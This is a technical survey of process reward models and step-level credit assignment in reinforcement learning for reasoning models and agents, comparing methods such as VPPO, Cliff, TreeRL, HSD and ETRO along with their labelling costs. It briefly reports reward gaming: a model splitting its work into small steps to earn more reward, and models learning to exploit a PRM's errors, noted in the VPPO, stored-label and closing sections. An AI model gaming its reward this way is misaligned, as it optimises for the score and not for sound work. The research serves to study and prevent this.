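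Rewarding the whole valid part unintentionally taught the model to split its work into many small steps, which put more text before the first error. The remedy was to withhold reward from the end of the valid part, over a stretch as long as the problem text. Liu and colleagues say this cut-off works in practice but is unlikely to be best everywhere.

The table compares VPPO with GRPO and two other methods that use step judgements, showing each method's average accuracy, in per cent, over eight sets of mathematics problems. "Mixed" averages the PRM's step scores and combines them with the answer reward, while "RTS" bases a failed solution's reward on its share of valid steps. Both give the whole solution a single reward.

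| Model | GRPO | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Mixed did worse than GRPO each time, so adding PRM scores to the reward can hurt performance, and the way of adding them matters. VPPO's gains are small and uneven. For the 8-billion-parameter model, over two-thirds of the average gain came from one contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, where the score rose from 5.4 to 12.9 per cent. With VPPO, the same model solved 59.9 per cent of AIME questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.3 per cent with GRPO, which suggests that VPPO preserved more ways of reaching the answer. Scoring the steps made training take about 1.1 times as long.

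*Know When to Stop* (2026) objects that VPPO needs a separate model to find the error. It also argues that splitting a solution once, into a valid part and a faulty part, doesn't suit solutions that change their answer several times.

### A teacher that marks the first mistake

*Cliff*, published in September 2026, replaces the PRM with a general language model as teacher. It marks the first mistake in the student's failed attempts, but only on problems it has solved itself. On the others, training falls back to GRPO. The method starts with the two GRPO advantages, A⁺ for right attempts and A⁻ for wrong ones, and assigns

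- A⁺ − b to every token of a right attempt
- λA⁺ − b to the tokens before the first mistake in a wrong one
- A⁻ − b to the tokens from the mistake onwards

Here *b* makes the average over all tokens zero, and λ sets how strongly to reward the valid part. Han and colleagues set λ to 0 in the main experiments. For the correct tank solution and branch A, A⁺ is 1, A⁻ is −1 and *b* is 0.2. The correct solution gets +0.8, branch A's valid steps get −0.2, and its last three steps get −1.2. According to the abstract, the valid part gets positive advantages, but with λ at 0 that happens only when *b* is negative. In their runs *b* was about 0.05, so the method mostly penalizes the valid steps slightly and doesn't reward them.

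Larger values of λ gave worse results. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered average accuracy from 65.7 to 64.0 per cent and lengthened the solutions from about 1,500 to 1,960 tokens. As in VPPO, directly rewarding the valid part encourages the model to make that part longer.

The researchers trained two small student models on mathematics and programming, with three teachers: an unnamed leading model, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B. An important baseline uses the teacher only to judge whether each attempt is right or wrong, and gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. The table shows average percentage accuracy with the leading model as teacher.

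| Student and subject | GRPO | GRPO with the teacher's verdict | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.68 | 62.37 | 65.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 24.20 | 24.83 | 25.96 |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 49.78 | 49.86 | 51.73 |
| Phi-4-mini, programming | 21.72 | 24.94 | 24.93 |

In mathematics, most of the gain comes from the position of the mistake. In the last row, all of the gain comes from the teacher's verdict, although the paper says that Cliff did best in every setting. Cliff also beat on-policy distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's word probabilities on the student's own solutions. With Qwen3-32B as teacher, Qwen3-4B reached 64.6 per cent in mathematics with Cliff and 58.2 per cent with distillation.

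The teacher's marks don't have to be exact. In a test on 50 failed solutions, the leading model's mark was within one sentence of the human mark in 82 per cent of cases, while Gemma's was that close in only 39 per cent. Qwen3-4B still reached 63.7 per cent with Gemma as its teacher, two points above GRPO. Hwang and colleagues had similarly found that moving the located error by a step hardly changed the trained solver. Checking the teacher's answer mattered more for weaker teachers. Without this check, Phi-4-mini with Gemma as its teacher fell to 48.3 per cent, below plain GRPO.

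### Branching during training

A developer can also get step-level credit with no error label at all, by branching while the model trains and counting how the branches end. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, start with six solutions to each problem. In each one they pick the two tokens where the model was least certain and write two new continuations from each, which gives 30 solutions in total. The value *V* of a step is the share of solutions passing through it that end right. Its reward is

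[(V − V of all solutions) + (V − V of the preceding step)] / √n

where *n* is the number of solutions that pass through the step. Dividing by √n keeps shared steps, which appear in many solutions, from dominating the training.

Suppose half of all solutions to the tank problem are right, and half of those that pass through step 2 are right. If every continuation after "15 + 5 = 20" fails, the two differences are −0.5 each and the reward before division is −1. If every continuation after "15 − 5 = 10" succeeds, the reward before division is +1, so the method has compared the two steps of a matched pair without anyone labelling them.

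With TreeRL, Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 44.5 per cent accuracy over five mathematics sets and one programming set, compared with 41.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. For two other models the gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but TreeRL trained on 30 solutions per problem and ordinary reinforcement learning on 16, because TreeRL's branches share their openings. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30, the average fell to 41.3, slightly below the ordinary method. The extra training examples may therefore explain much of the gain. TreeRL's sampling was also about twice as slow. *Re²* (2026) also samples several prefixes and several continuations of each, but uses them to teach the model when to start a solution again.

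Even plain GRPO compares branches to some extent. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that when several attempts share an opening, the combined effect on the shared tokens is the same as if each token had the attempts' average reward. If the group is the correct tank solution and branch A, steps 1 and 2 get +1 from the correct solution and −1 from the branch, which cancel. The finding that all tokens of an attempt get equal credit still holds, because it concerns a single attempt before the effects are added up. In training with six attempts per problem, 99.8 per cent of groups contained some shared opening. However, even a few shared words count as an opening, and once an attempt has separated from all others, its remaining steps still all get the same credit.

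### What a first-error label adds

VPPO and Cliff locate errors in new solutions, so neither looks up a stored label during training. Stored labels affect training through the PRM, if there is one. As the reasoning model changes, a fixed PRM may misjudge mistakes unlike those it was trained on, and the model may learn to exploit the PRM's errors. Hou and colleagues give both problems as reasons for using fresh outcomes, which always reflect what the current model can do.

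The label is most useful when outcomes give no information. If every attempt at a problem fails, all values and rewards in TreeRL are zero, but VPPO can still separate valid steps from wrong ones. Cliff could do so in principle, but Han and colleagues skip such groups to save compute. A label can also mark where the error begins within the part of an attempt that no other attempt shares. If branch A had contained a valid step between the branch point and the error, the label could have kept that step from being penalized, without further sampling.

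*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) offers another way to learn from problems that the model always fails. It gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and adjusts how much it gives during training so that some attempts succeed and others fail, ideally about half. This method also branches from a correct solution and needs no error labels, but someone has to supply the solution. VPPO needs only a known answer, but it relies on the PRM being accurate on these hard problems, where PRMs tend to be weakest.

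In these experiments, VPPO's average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 1.4 to 1.9 points, Cliff's was 1.1 to 4.0 in mathematics, and TreeRL's was 1.3 to 2.9. The models, problems and baselines differ too much to rank the three methods. A fair test would train the same model with each method using the same total compute, including any used by the teacher or PRM, and would give plain GRPO enough extra attempts to match that total. Until someone runs that test, a developer whose model solves most problems in at least some attempts has little reason to build a set of error labels just for reinforcement learning. The case for training on located errors is stronger if a good PRM already exists, or if the model fails every attempt at many of the training problems.

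## Solutions that correct themselves and agents that act

Labelling only the first error assumes that the solution doesn't recover from it. This suits short solutions, but current reasoning models write long ones in which they try an approach, detect a mistake and go back. The table continues branch A of the tank problem with a correction of this kind. Its success counts are invented and assume a completer that usually detects the mistake too.

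| Step | Branch A with a correction | First-error label | Label for every step | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 litres are in | correct | correct | 8 |
| 2 | 90 litres remain | correct | correct | 8 |
| 3 | rate is 15 + 5 = 20 | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| 4 | 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 more minutes | none | wrong | 5 |
| 5 | wait, a leak takes water out, so the rate is 15 − 5 = 10 | none | correct | 8 |
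| 6 | 90 ÷ 10 = 9 more minutes | none | correct | 8 |
| 7 | 10 + 9 = 19 minutes in all | none | correct | 8 |

The first-error convention leaves step 5 unlabelled, although a PRM should learn to reward this kind of step. Hard labels from completions would mark all seven steps correct. Because the branch ends in 19, the answer check would discard it before anyone looked for an error.

A developer also can't assume that the steps of the starting solution are valid, because a long solution with the right answer may contain several abandoned attempts. Lu and colleagues rejected right-answer solutions that contained words such as "apologies", but a filter like that would probably reject most solutions by a model that habitually checks its work.

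The first error in a failed solution may not be what caused the failure. If the corrected branch ended with "9 minutes in all", step 3 would still be the first error, but step 7 would have caused the wrong answer.

### How often models recover

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which reasoning models had to continue from a wrong first step as if they had written it themselves. Accuracy typically fell by only 3.7 to 11.4 per cent, and the large Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected. If models like these completed the solutions, a completion test would label many wrong first steps as correct.

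A model can recover from an error without explicitly correcting it. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B openly went back and recovered from 42.7 per cent of the errors planted in GSM8K solutions and 81.9 per cent of those in MATH500 solutions. Models of the R1 family explicitly corrected fewer than 6 per cent of the GSM8K errors, but in 55 to 78 per cent of cases they left the error uncorrected and still gave the right answer. Xie and colleagues' cleaning method finds only explicit corrections, so with an R1 model as completer it would miss most of the misleading successes on such problems.

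*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations after an altered step by whether the model bypasses the error without mentioning it, corrects it, or carries it forward. Continuations that carried the error forward reused more of the text found only in the altered step. A labeller could treat this kind of reuse, such as the 20 in "90 ÷ 20", as a sign that an error is still affecting the solution.

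Completion tests still show where a model stops recovering from its errors, because its success rate drops there, but this point may be long after the first false step. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B solutions to the 2026 AIME at ten equally spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples shown, the success rate was high from the early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

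### Labelling the steps after an error

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how well existing PRMs handle corrections. They collected solutions that reached the right answer, some with no wrong steps and others with errors that were later corrected, and used three PRMs to classify each solution as correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98 per cent of the error-free solutions and 88 per cent of the corrected ones. For the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, the figures were 79 and 27 per cent.

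Their remedy is to label every step. A step that contains a new error is wrong. For a sound step that follows an earlier error, they use two rules:

- **Error propagation:** if the step builds on the error without correcting it or starting a new approach, it is wrong.
- **Error cessation:** if the step corrects the error or introduces a new, error-free approach, it is correct.

These rules give the fourth column of the table above. A language model judge applies them, with access to the known answer. In the researchers' example, a solver compares the average speeds of five runners and works out 4 ÷ 2.5 as 0.625. The judge marks steps 1 to 4 correct and step 5, which contains this error, wrong. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using the wrong speed. Step 8 begins "Wait, let's recheck" but divides the wrong way round again, so it is also wrong. Step 9 corrects the speed to 1.6, and the last three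 steps are correct. Step 7 also begins with "Wait", so searching for that word would have placed the correction two steps too early.

The judge has to be good at mathematics. Human annotators accepted 96.3 per cent of the verdicts by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but 72.6 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8 per cent of GPT-4o's. The annotators read each judge's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more lenient.

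Yang and colleagues trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million labelled samples, apparently single steps. When this PRM chose among 64 solutions from a small model, accuracy on MATH500 was 81.6 per cent, compared with 77.8 for the best of five other PRMs. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, it tied with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM at 26.7 per cent. On single steps, its F1 score was 82.8, and the next best was 76.8. However, o1 helped to label both the training data and the single-step test, which may favour the new PRM.

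They also labelled nearly a million of the same steps with eight completions each. Two completers gave the same hard label to only 79 per cent of steps in a sample of 1,000 solutions, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, PRMs trained on the completion labels reached 76.0 per cent, and those trained on the judge's labels reached 78.6 per cent.

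The most important comparison is with ordinary first-error labels from the same judge. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the PRM chose among 64 solutions:

| Training labels | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 78.0 | 20.0 |
| Up to the first error, extra solutions to match the number of labels | 79.2 | 16.7 |
| Every step | 79.2 | 23.3 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two approaches tie on MATH500 and differ by two questions on AIME. Labelling every step gets more labels out of each solution, but this experiment gives little evidence that a PRM learns anything from the later labels that it couldn't learn from earlier ones.

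### A probability of breaking and of repairing

A label for every step still requires a judge. Gan and colleagues try to learn about repairs from final answers instead. Their method, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), assumes that after every step the argument is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For step *t*, the PRM predicts a break probability *a*, the chance that the step makes a valid argument invalid, and a repair probability *b*, the chance that it makes an invalid one valid. If *p(t)* is the probability that the argument is valid after step *t*, then

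p(t) = p(t − 1) × (1 − a) + (1 − p(t − 1)) × b

Suppose the argument of the corrected branch A is valid with probability 0.9 after step 2. Step 3 adds the leak to the inflow, and the PRM gives it *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1:

p(3) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10

Assume that step 4 leaves this unchanged. Step 5 corrects the rate, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8:

p(5) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81

If *b* were always zero, *p(5)* would be only 0.08, and later values could not be higher. The formula would then be the product used by Conditional Reward Modeling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*. The paper presents it as a strength that the reward stays low for all steps after the first error.

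RSP's step labels come from a fifth of PRM800K. They contain hardly any repairs because the annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so the PRM must learn about repairs from a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong. If a solution ends correctly but the PRM has classified an early prefix as invalid, training can reduce the loss by raising the repair probability of a later step or by lowering the break probability of the earlier step. Only the step labels discourage lowering the break probability.

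The table compares RSP with a version of itself without repairs, with Conditional Reward Modeling trained on the same data, and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on far more step labels. The first three result columns show percentage accuracy averaged over several models or problem sets, and the last shows the F1 score on ProcessBench.

| PRM | Choosing a solution | Beam search | Reinforcement learning | Finding the first error |
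|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| RSP without repairs | 73.6 | 68.9 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 73.4 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.1 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 70.5 |

Allowing repairs added between 0.8 and 3.3 points. RSP without repairs still has most of the lead over Conditional Reward Modeling in beam search and on ProcessBench, so most of that lead must come from other differences, such as the network design and the loss. ProcessBench tests only whether a PRM finds the first error, so it can't show whether the PRM recognises a correction.

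One result suggests that first-error labels suit reasoning models badly. A PRM trained only on the PRM800K labels chose among solutions by six models. Its choices were correct more often than a single random solution for five of the models, but less often for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length (46.0 per cent compared with 51.6). RSP reached 63.3 per cent for this model, but a PRM trained only on answer labels reached 62.4, so the answer labels account for most of the improvement. The random-solution score of 51.6 per cent is also surprisingly low for this model on MATH500, and a limit on solution length may have affected the result.

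It is doubtful whether *a* and *b* mean what their names suggest. The update can also be written as

p(t) = b + (1 − a − b) × p(t − 1)

For a routine step that neither introduces nor corrects an error, both probabilities should be near zero and the factor in brackets near one. But in the trained PRM the median factor was 0.09, so the score after a typical step hardly depends on the score before it. Gan and colleagues call this selective propagation, but it could also mean that the PRM mostly scores each prefix from scratch.

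### Where an error starts and where it shows

Even in a solution without corrections, a labeller who reads forwards can name the wrong step, as with the equation 150 + 10*t* = 240 for the total filling time *t*, which looks reasonable until the solver gets *t* = 9. Wang and colleagues, who distinguish the origin of an error from its exposure, also propose a method for finding the origin, called PRO:

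1. A language model checks whether each step follows from what precedes it, and whether it is a sound basis for the next step.
2. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, the model splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest remaining failure is the exposure.
3. The model lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one and checks whether the rewritten step fits its surroundings.
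4. Using these results, it picks the most plausible origin.

In the example, rewriting the equation as 150 + 10(*t* − 10) = 240 gives *t* = 19 and removes the contradiction, but rewriting only the last step leaves the faulty equation in place.

The main comparison is with GoV, which checks blocks of steps forwards. On 400 GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, PRO's F1 score differed from GoV's by between −0.2 and +1.1 points, depending on the language model. On 450 chains of medical reasoning, half with a planted error, PRO gained between 2.3 and 19.5 points. It named the exact planted step in 27 to 42 per cent of the faulty chains, compared with 12 to 34 per cent for GoV, but it also rejected more sound chains. In an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, PRO was slightly worse at a depth of two (98.4 against 99.4 per cent) and clearly better at a depth of eight (56.5 against 46.6). These results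 fit the idea that looking for an error's origin helps most when the error has time to spread, and they also mean that PRO adds almost nothing on short word problems.

In one of the medical chains, about a child with type 1 diabetes, step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although these cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV selected step 5, and PRO correctly selected step 2. But the claim in step 2 doesn't obviously lead to the wrong word in step 5, so the chain may contain two separate errors.

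Completion tests are less prone to this problem because they measure how a step affects the final answer. Once the faulty equation is in the prefix, most completions will solve it and answer 9, so the success rate drops at the step that introduced the error unless the completing model corrects it.

### Agents and the problem of going back

An agent works in turns, each of which corresponds to a step in a solution. In each turn, the agent takes an action, sees what has changed and decides what to do next. As in a long solution, an early mistake may be harmless. For example, an agent that opens the wrong product page can usually return to the search results.

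Branching is harder with agents, however. The prefix of a written solution is only text, so a model can continue it any number of times. To continue an agent's run from turn 6, a developer must also restore the website, files or database to their state at that point. A simulator can replay the earlier actions, and Shen and colleagues restarted their software-repair agent this way. But a developer can't undo a sent email, and a live website may have changed since the first run.

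One alternative is to compare runs that already exist. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, developed such a method for mathematics and programming, called Hindsight Self-Distillation (HSD). They did not test it on agents, but later work on agents cites it. The model makes eight attempts at a problem. For each failed attempt, the method picks a successful one at random, and the same model rereads the failed attempt with the successful one and the answer in its prompt. Every token of the failed attempt then gets the credit

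ln[p(token | problem, successful attempt, text so far) / p(token | problem, text so far)]

Suppose the model normally gives the plus sign in "15 + 5" a probability of 0.3, but only 0.03 when it is given the correct tank solution. The credit for the plus sign is then ln(0.03/0.3) = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3. The credit is close to zero for the opening tokens that the attempt shares with the correct solution. In 512 failed attempts, about 55 per cent of the total credit, ignoring its sign, fell within eight tokens of the point where the attempt first differed from the correct solution. The share was 19 per cent when the model was given only the answer.

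The first difference need not be an error, as branch B shows, and here it usually comes very early. Failed attempts at the 2025 AIME shared a median of only 58 tokens with their successful partner, so many of the differences were probably just wording. The method can tolerate this because of a result that follows from Bayes' rule. Among successful attempts only, the probability of a next token is

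p(token) × V(prefix with the token) / V(prefix)

where *V* is the prefix value. A harmless choice of words leaves *V* unchanged, so successful attempts make that choice as often as all attempts do. Over many comparisons, the pushes for and against it should cancel out, while the pushes against a real error add up. A developer who stored each first difference as a label would lose this averaging.

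After training with HSD, Qwen3-8B scored 28.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 21.6 per cent with GRPO and 25.7 per cent with the best other method. Qwen3-32B scored 41.7 per cent with HSD, 34.5 per cent with GRPO and 38.6 per cent with the best other method. Each training step for the 8-billion-parameter model took just over twice as long with HSD as with GRPO. HSD also needs both a failed and a successful attempt at the same problem. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and has a 25 per cent chance of success on each, an average of 65 per cent of the attempts are failures that can be paired with a success. There are no such pairs for problems that the model never solves.

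### The first error that an agent doesn't recover from

Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distill Until Divergence*, also reread a run with a hint, but use a different label for agents. Their method, ETRO, looks for the earliest turn with a wrong decision that was decisive for the failure and that later actions did not correct. In the tank solution that corrects its rate and then answers 9, this label would fall on step 7.

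A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, reads the whole run and identifies this turn. It also writes two hints: one describes a good general approach to the task, and the other describes the mistake and gives a better action. The agent's model then recomputes the log-probability of each token in its run with a hint in the prompt. The change in log-probability, multiplied by 0.001, is added to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The general hint is used for the turns before the error, and the hint about the mistake is used for the turn containing it. Later turns use only the GRPO advantage.

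The reason for stopping there is that a hint may no longer fit the situation after the agent has gone wrong. To test this, Huang and Zhu estimated how good each action was without restoring any earlier states. They pooled turns from eight runs of the same task in which the agent saw the same observation, and compared the average outcome after each action with the average for all actions. The pooled turns serve as branches that arose by chance, though the same screen can follow different histories. The correlation between the general hint's effect and the quality of the action was 0.59 before the error and 0.01 after it.

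They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and varied where the hints applied:

| Hints | Tasks completed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 62.0 |
| General hint throughout | 77.2 |
| ETRO, with the general hint continued after the error | 77.6 |
| ETRO, with a random turn in place of the error | 72.8 |
| ETRO | 80.8 |

With 500 test tasks, the standard error of each figure is about 1.8 points, so the 3.2 points gained by stopping at the error could be due to chance. The eight-point loss from using a random turn is better evidence that the position of the error matters. ETRO also did better than eight other methods on WebShop, household tasks and search questions, but Huang and Zhu took those methods' figures from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the lead.

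In 84 of 100 failed WebShop runs that were checked, the language model named the same turn as a human annotator. Only one person read each run, so it is unclear how often two people would agree. Calling a turn decisive is also a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which can't be settled by reading a single run.

Where a simulator allows it, branching can test that judgement. Huang and Zhu used a similar method to measure recovery. They replayed part of a run, forced a plausible wrong action, and let differently trained agents continue from there. The ETRO agent completed 63.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 54.6 per cent for the agent whose general hint continued after the error. The same replay could check a located error by comparing completions from just before and just after it.

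### What to keep and what to relabel

Sampling branches and checking their answers work as before for long solutions. The search by completions also works, provided the developer reads its result as the point where recovery becomes unlikely. That result can guide a decision about where to restart, but the developer should check the earlier steps before using it as a validity label.

A correct solution can contain invalid steps, so a judge should label its steps before anyone branches from it, or the developer should branch only from prefixes that the judge has approved. The first error is still worth recording, because an incorrect step is still incorrect even if the solver corrects it later. But a PRM that will score long solutions also needs labels for the steps after the first error, which should record whether each step builds on an unresolved error.

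For agents, the more useful label is the first decisive error that the agent doesn't recover from, since a detour it has reversed may do no harm beyond losing time. But when an action can't be undone, the first wrong step matters even if the task succeeds.

Corrections also supply training data that the original procedure would miss. In the corrected branch A, "15 + 5 = 20" and "15 − 5 = 10" could each come right after step 2, so the solver has written a matched pair without branching. A developer would only have to move the corrected calculation to just after step 2, remove the word "wait", and confirm that the correction is right.

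## Cost and quality compared with human step labels

Developers label steps automatically mainly to reduce cost, so they need to know what human labels cost and how much quality they lose without them. Most comparisons use PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset from 2023.

### How people labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues gave labellers problems from MATH with step-by-step solutions by a model based on GPT-4. The labellers also saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They didn't get a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one route. For each step they chose one of three labels:

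- positive, if the step is correct and reasonable and moves the solution forward
- neutral, if it is correct, reasonable and easy to check but makes no progress
- negative in all other cases

In the tank problem, "the tank holds 240 litres" would be neutral, "240 − 150 = 90" positive and "15 + 5 = 20" negative. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat doubtful steps, and they got the best results by counting them as correct.

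In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps after the same prefix, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one. If all the alternatives were negative, labellers could write a step themselves. This manual branching can produce matched pairs directly, but many alternatives were repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. The first phase contributed about 40,000 labels, 5 per cent of the total. For the rest, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

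The researchers also chose which solutions people labelled. In each of ten rounds, their current PRM ranked new solutions, and labellers received the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, each of which contained at least one step the PRM had misjudged. In a smaller experiment, a large PRM replaced the labellers, and choosing mainly such solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. That estimate comes from a fixed ranking model. When the researchers retrained the ranking model between rounds, as in the main project, training became unstable and the results were no better.

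Before the second phase, each labeller had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75 per cent of the time. Each round then included 10 to 20 more test problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose work declined too much. The 75 per cent threshold was an entry requirement and doesn't measure how accurate the labels were. The paper doesn't report what the labelling cost or how often labellers agreed with each other.

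The full dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers removed the test questions and the steps that labellers couldn't finish, which cut the number of labels by about a quarter. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training, or about 11 per solution.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spent over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, labelling a test set of 200 Olympiad-level solutions with 1,860 steps in total. That is two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. MATH problems are much easier, so a typical solution should take far less time.

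### What an automatic label costs

With Luo and colleagues' settings of 16 pieces per solution and eight completions per test, a binary search takes about 32 completions, while testing every piece takes 128. Completions from later prefixes are shorter. If the first error is equally likely to be in any piece, the search's completions average half the length of a solution, so the search generates about as much text as 16 complete solutions.

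The labeller also needs a failed branch to search. If a model succeeds from the chosen prefix with probability *p*, getting one failure takes an average of

1 / (1 − p)

samples. The table adds this to the cost of finding the error.

| Success rate *p* | Samples per failure | Total with binary search | Total with all 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 34 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 42 | 138 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 132 | 228 |

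When the model succeeds half the time, binary search reduces the total number of samples by a factor of 3.8. At a 99 per cent success rate, the factor is only 1.7, because most of the samples are used to get the model to fail. For a strong model, choosing harder problems or prefixes can therefore save more samples than improving the search. Obtaining the correct solution also adds to the total, but all branches from it share that addition.

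Sun and colleagues measured about 53,000 generated tokens per wrong solution for ordinary binary search and about 34,000 for the adaptive version. For a rough comparison, suppose that a million generated tokens cost one dollar, and that a labeller earns 30 dollars an hour and needs five minutes per solution. The ordinary search then costs about five cents per solution, and the labeller 2.50 dollars. Completions in that study averaged about 320 tokens, so ten attempts to get a failure would add less than a cent, and a hundred would add about three cents.

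Luo and colleagues report a much larger saving from their method, OmegaPRM. With the same compute, it produced 15 million data points and step-by-step testing produced 200,000, a factor of 75. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the 15 million. The binary search explains a factor of about four, and it is hard to see how reusing completions could account for the rest. If each of the 200,000 data points was a step label based on eight completions, the budget was 1.6 million completions. OmegaPRM would then have produced more than nine labels per completion, even though it also uses eight completions for every prefix it tests. The figures make more sense if the 200,000 were whole solutions with about 16 labelled steps each, which would make the saving per label about fivefold, but Luo and colleagues don't explain how they counted data points.

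### Labelling without completions

Some methods from 2026 need no completions at all. The cheapest one that still labels each step is CPMI, short for contrastive pointwise mutual information, from *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. It measures how much a step changes a language model's probabilities for the known answer and for several wrong ones. For any answer *a*, let

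d(a) = ln p(a | problem with the step) − ln p(a | problem without it)

A step's score is *d* for the known answer minus the average *d* for the wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is 19 and the only wrong answer is 14.5. If the step "15 + 5 = 20" lowers the probability of 19 from 0.10 to 0.05 and raises that of 14.5 from 0.05 to 0.40, it scores −0.7 − 2.1 = −2.8. If the step "15 − 5 = 10" instead raises the probability of 19 from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers that of 14.5 from 0.05 to 0.02, it scores 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0.

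The model computes these probabilities by reading text, so it only has to generate the wrong answers, normally four per problem. This took 84 per cent less time than generating eight completions per step and produced 98 per cent fewer tokens. The time saving is smaller because reading also takes compute. A process reward model (PRM) trained on the scores averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on completion labels for the same solutions.

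CPMI still needs a known answer, and it measures whether a step is informative rather than whether it is valid, so a true but routine step that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero. Scores for the first steps are noisy because the model is still far from an answer. Using completions for the first step and CPMI for the others raised the ProcessBench average to 36.8 and still took 70 per cent less time than using completions for every step. For every PRM in this comparison, the experimenters chose the cut-off that gave the best result on each test set, so the scores are somewhat too high to compare with those from other papers.

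Jia and colleagues label only the whole solution as right or wrong and let the PRM work out which steps are responsible. They treat this as multiple-instance learning, in which a learner receives bags of items and a bag counts as positive if at least one of its items does. Here the bag is a solution, the items are its prefixes, and a positive prefix is one that contains an error. The PRM gives each prefix an error probability *p(t)*, and the method combines these into a single probability for the solution:

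Σ w(t) × p(t), where w(t) is proportional to exp(p(t) / α)

Training compares the result with the right-or-wrong label. A small α brings the result close to the largest *p(t)*, and a large α brings it close to the plain average. Using the largest value alone would match the definition exactly, but when Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM learned to score only complete solutions and gave all earlier prefixes the same uninformative value. If the PRM gives the five prefixes of branch A the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the result with α = 1 is 0.63, between the plain average of 0.52 and the largest value of 0.9.

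Under a mild assumption about the data, the true prefix labels provably minimise the expected loss if α is small enough, but the main experiments use α = 1, which is not small. The two valid prefixes of branch A each keep 12 per cent of the weight, so training the PRM to mark the solution as wrong can also raise their error probabilities. The PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, while PRMs with the same base model trained on labels from completions averaged between 27.8 and 38.1. Part of ProcessBench was also used to choose α.

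This method avoids sampling completions, but it uses final answers to judge whether the reasoning is sound. A solution that reaches the right answer through a false step therefore trains the PRM to treat all its prefixes as valid. When Jia and colleagues instead used solutions from PRM800K and marked a solution wrong only if people had found a wrong step in it, their best setting nearly matched training on the human step labels. This suggests that accurate labels for whole solutions contain most of the useful information. But such labels aren't much cheaper than step labels because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, judging a solution without a final answer to check means finding its first mistake.

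Gadetsky and colleagues don't need known answers either. They put a plus or minus sign after each step and calculate the probability a language model assigns to the signs. To test whether branch A goes wrong at step 3, they add the log-probabilities of a plus after steps 1 and 2 and a minus after step 3. The model scores about 13 solutions in one long text, so earlier solutions and their signs serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM built on the same model to choose error positions with high scores. The score could favour trivial answers, such as marking the first step of every solution as wrong, so they added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the predictions in a batch are "first step" or "no error".

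Training the process reward model (PRM) without human labels took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the same kind of PRM trained on human labels. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained without human labels averaged 48.4, while the underlying model averaged 37.2 when it judged solutions one at a time. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the PRM trained with human labels scored 60.0 per cent and the one trained without them scored 60.1 per cent.

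The unsupervised process reward model (PRM) was more robust than the PRM trained on human labels when each was the only reward in reinforcement learning. Two of the three language models completed training with the unsupervised PRM. With the human-label PRM, one of those two collapsed in under 50 iterations and the other after several hundred. The third model eventually learned to exploit both PRMs, but it took longer with the unsupervised one.

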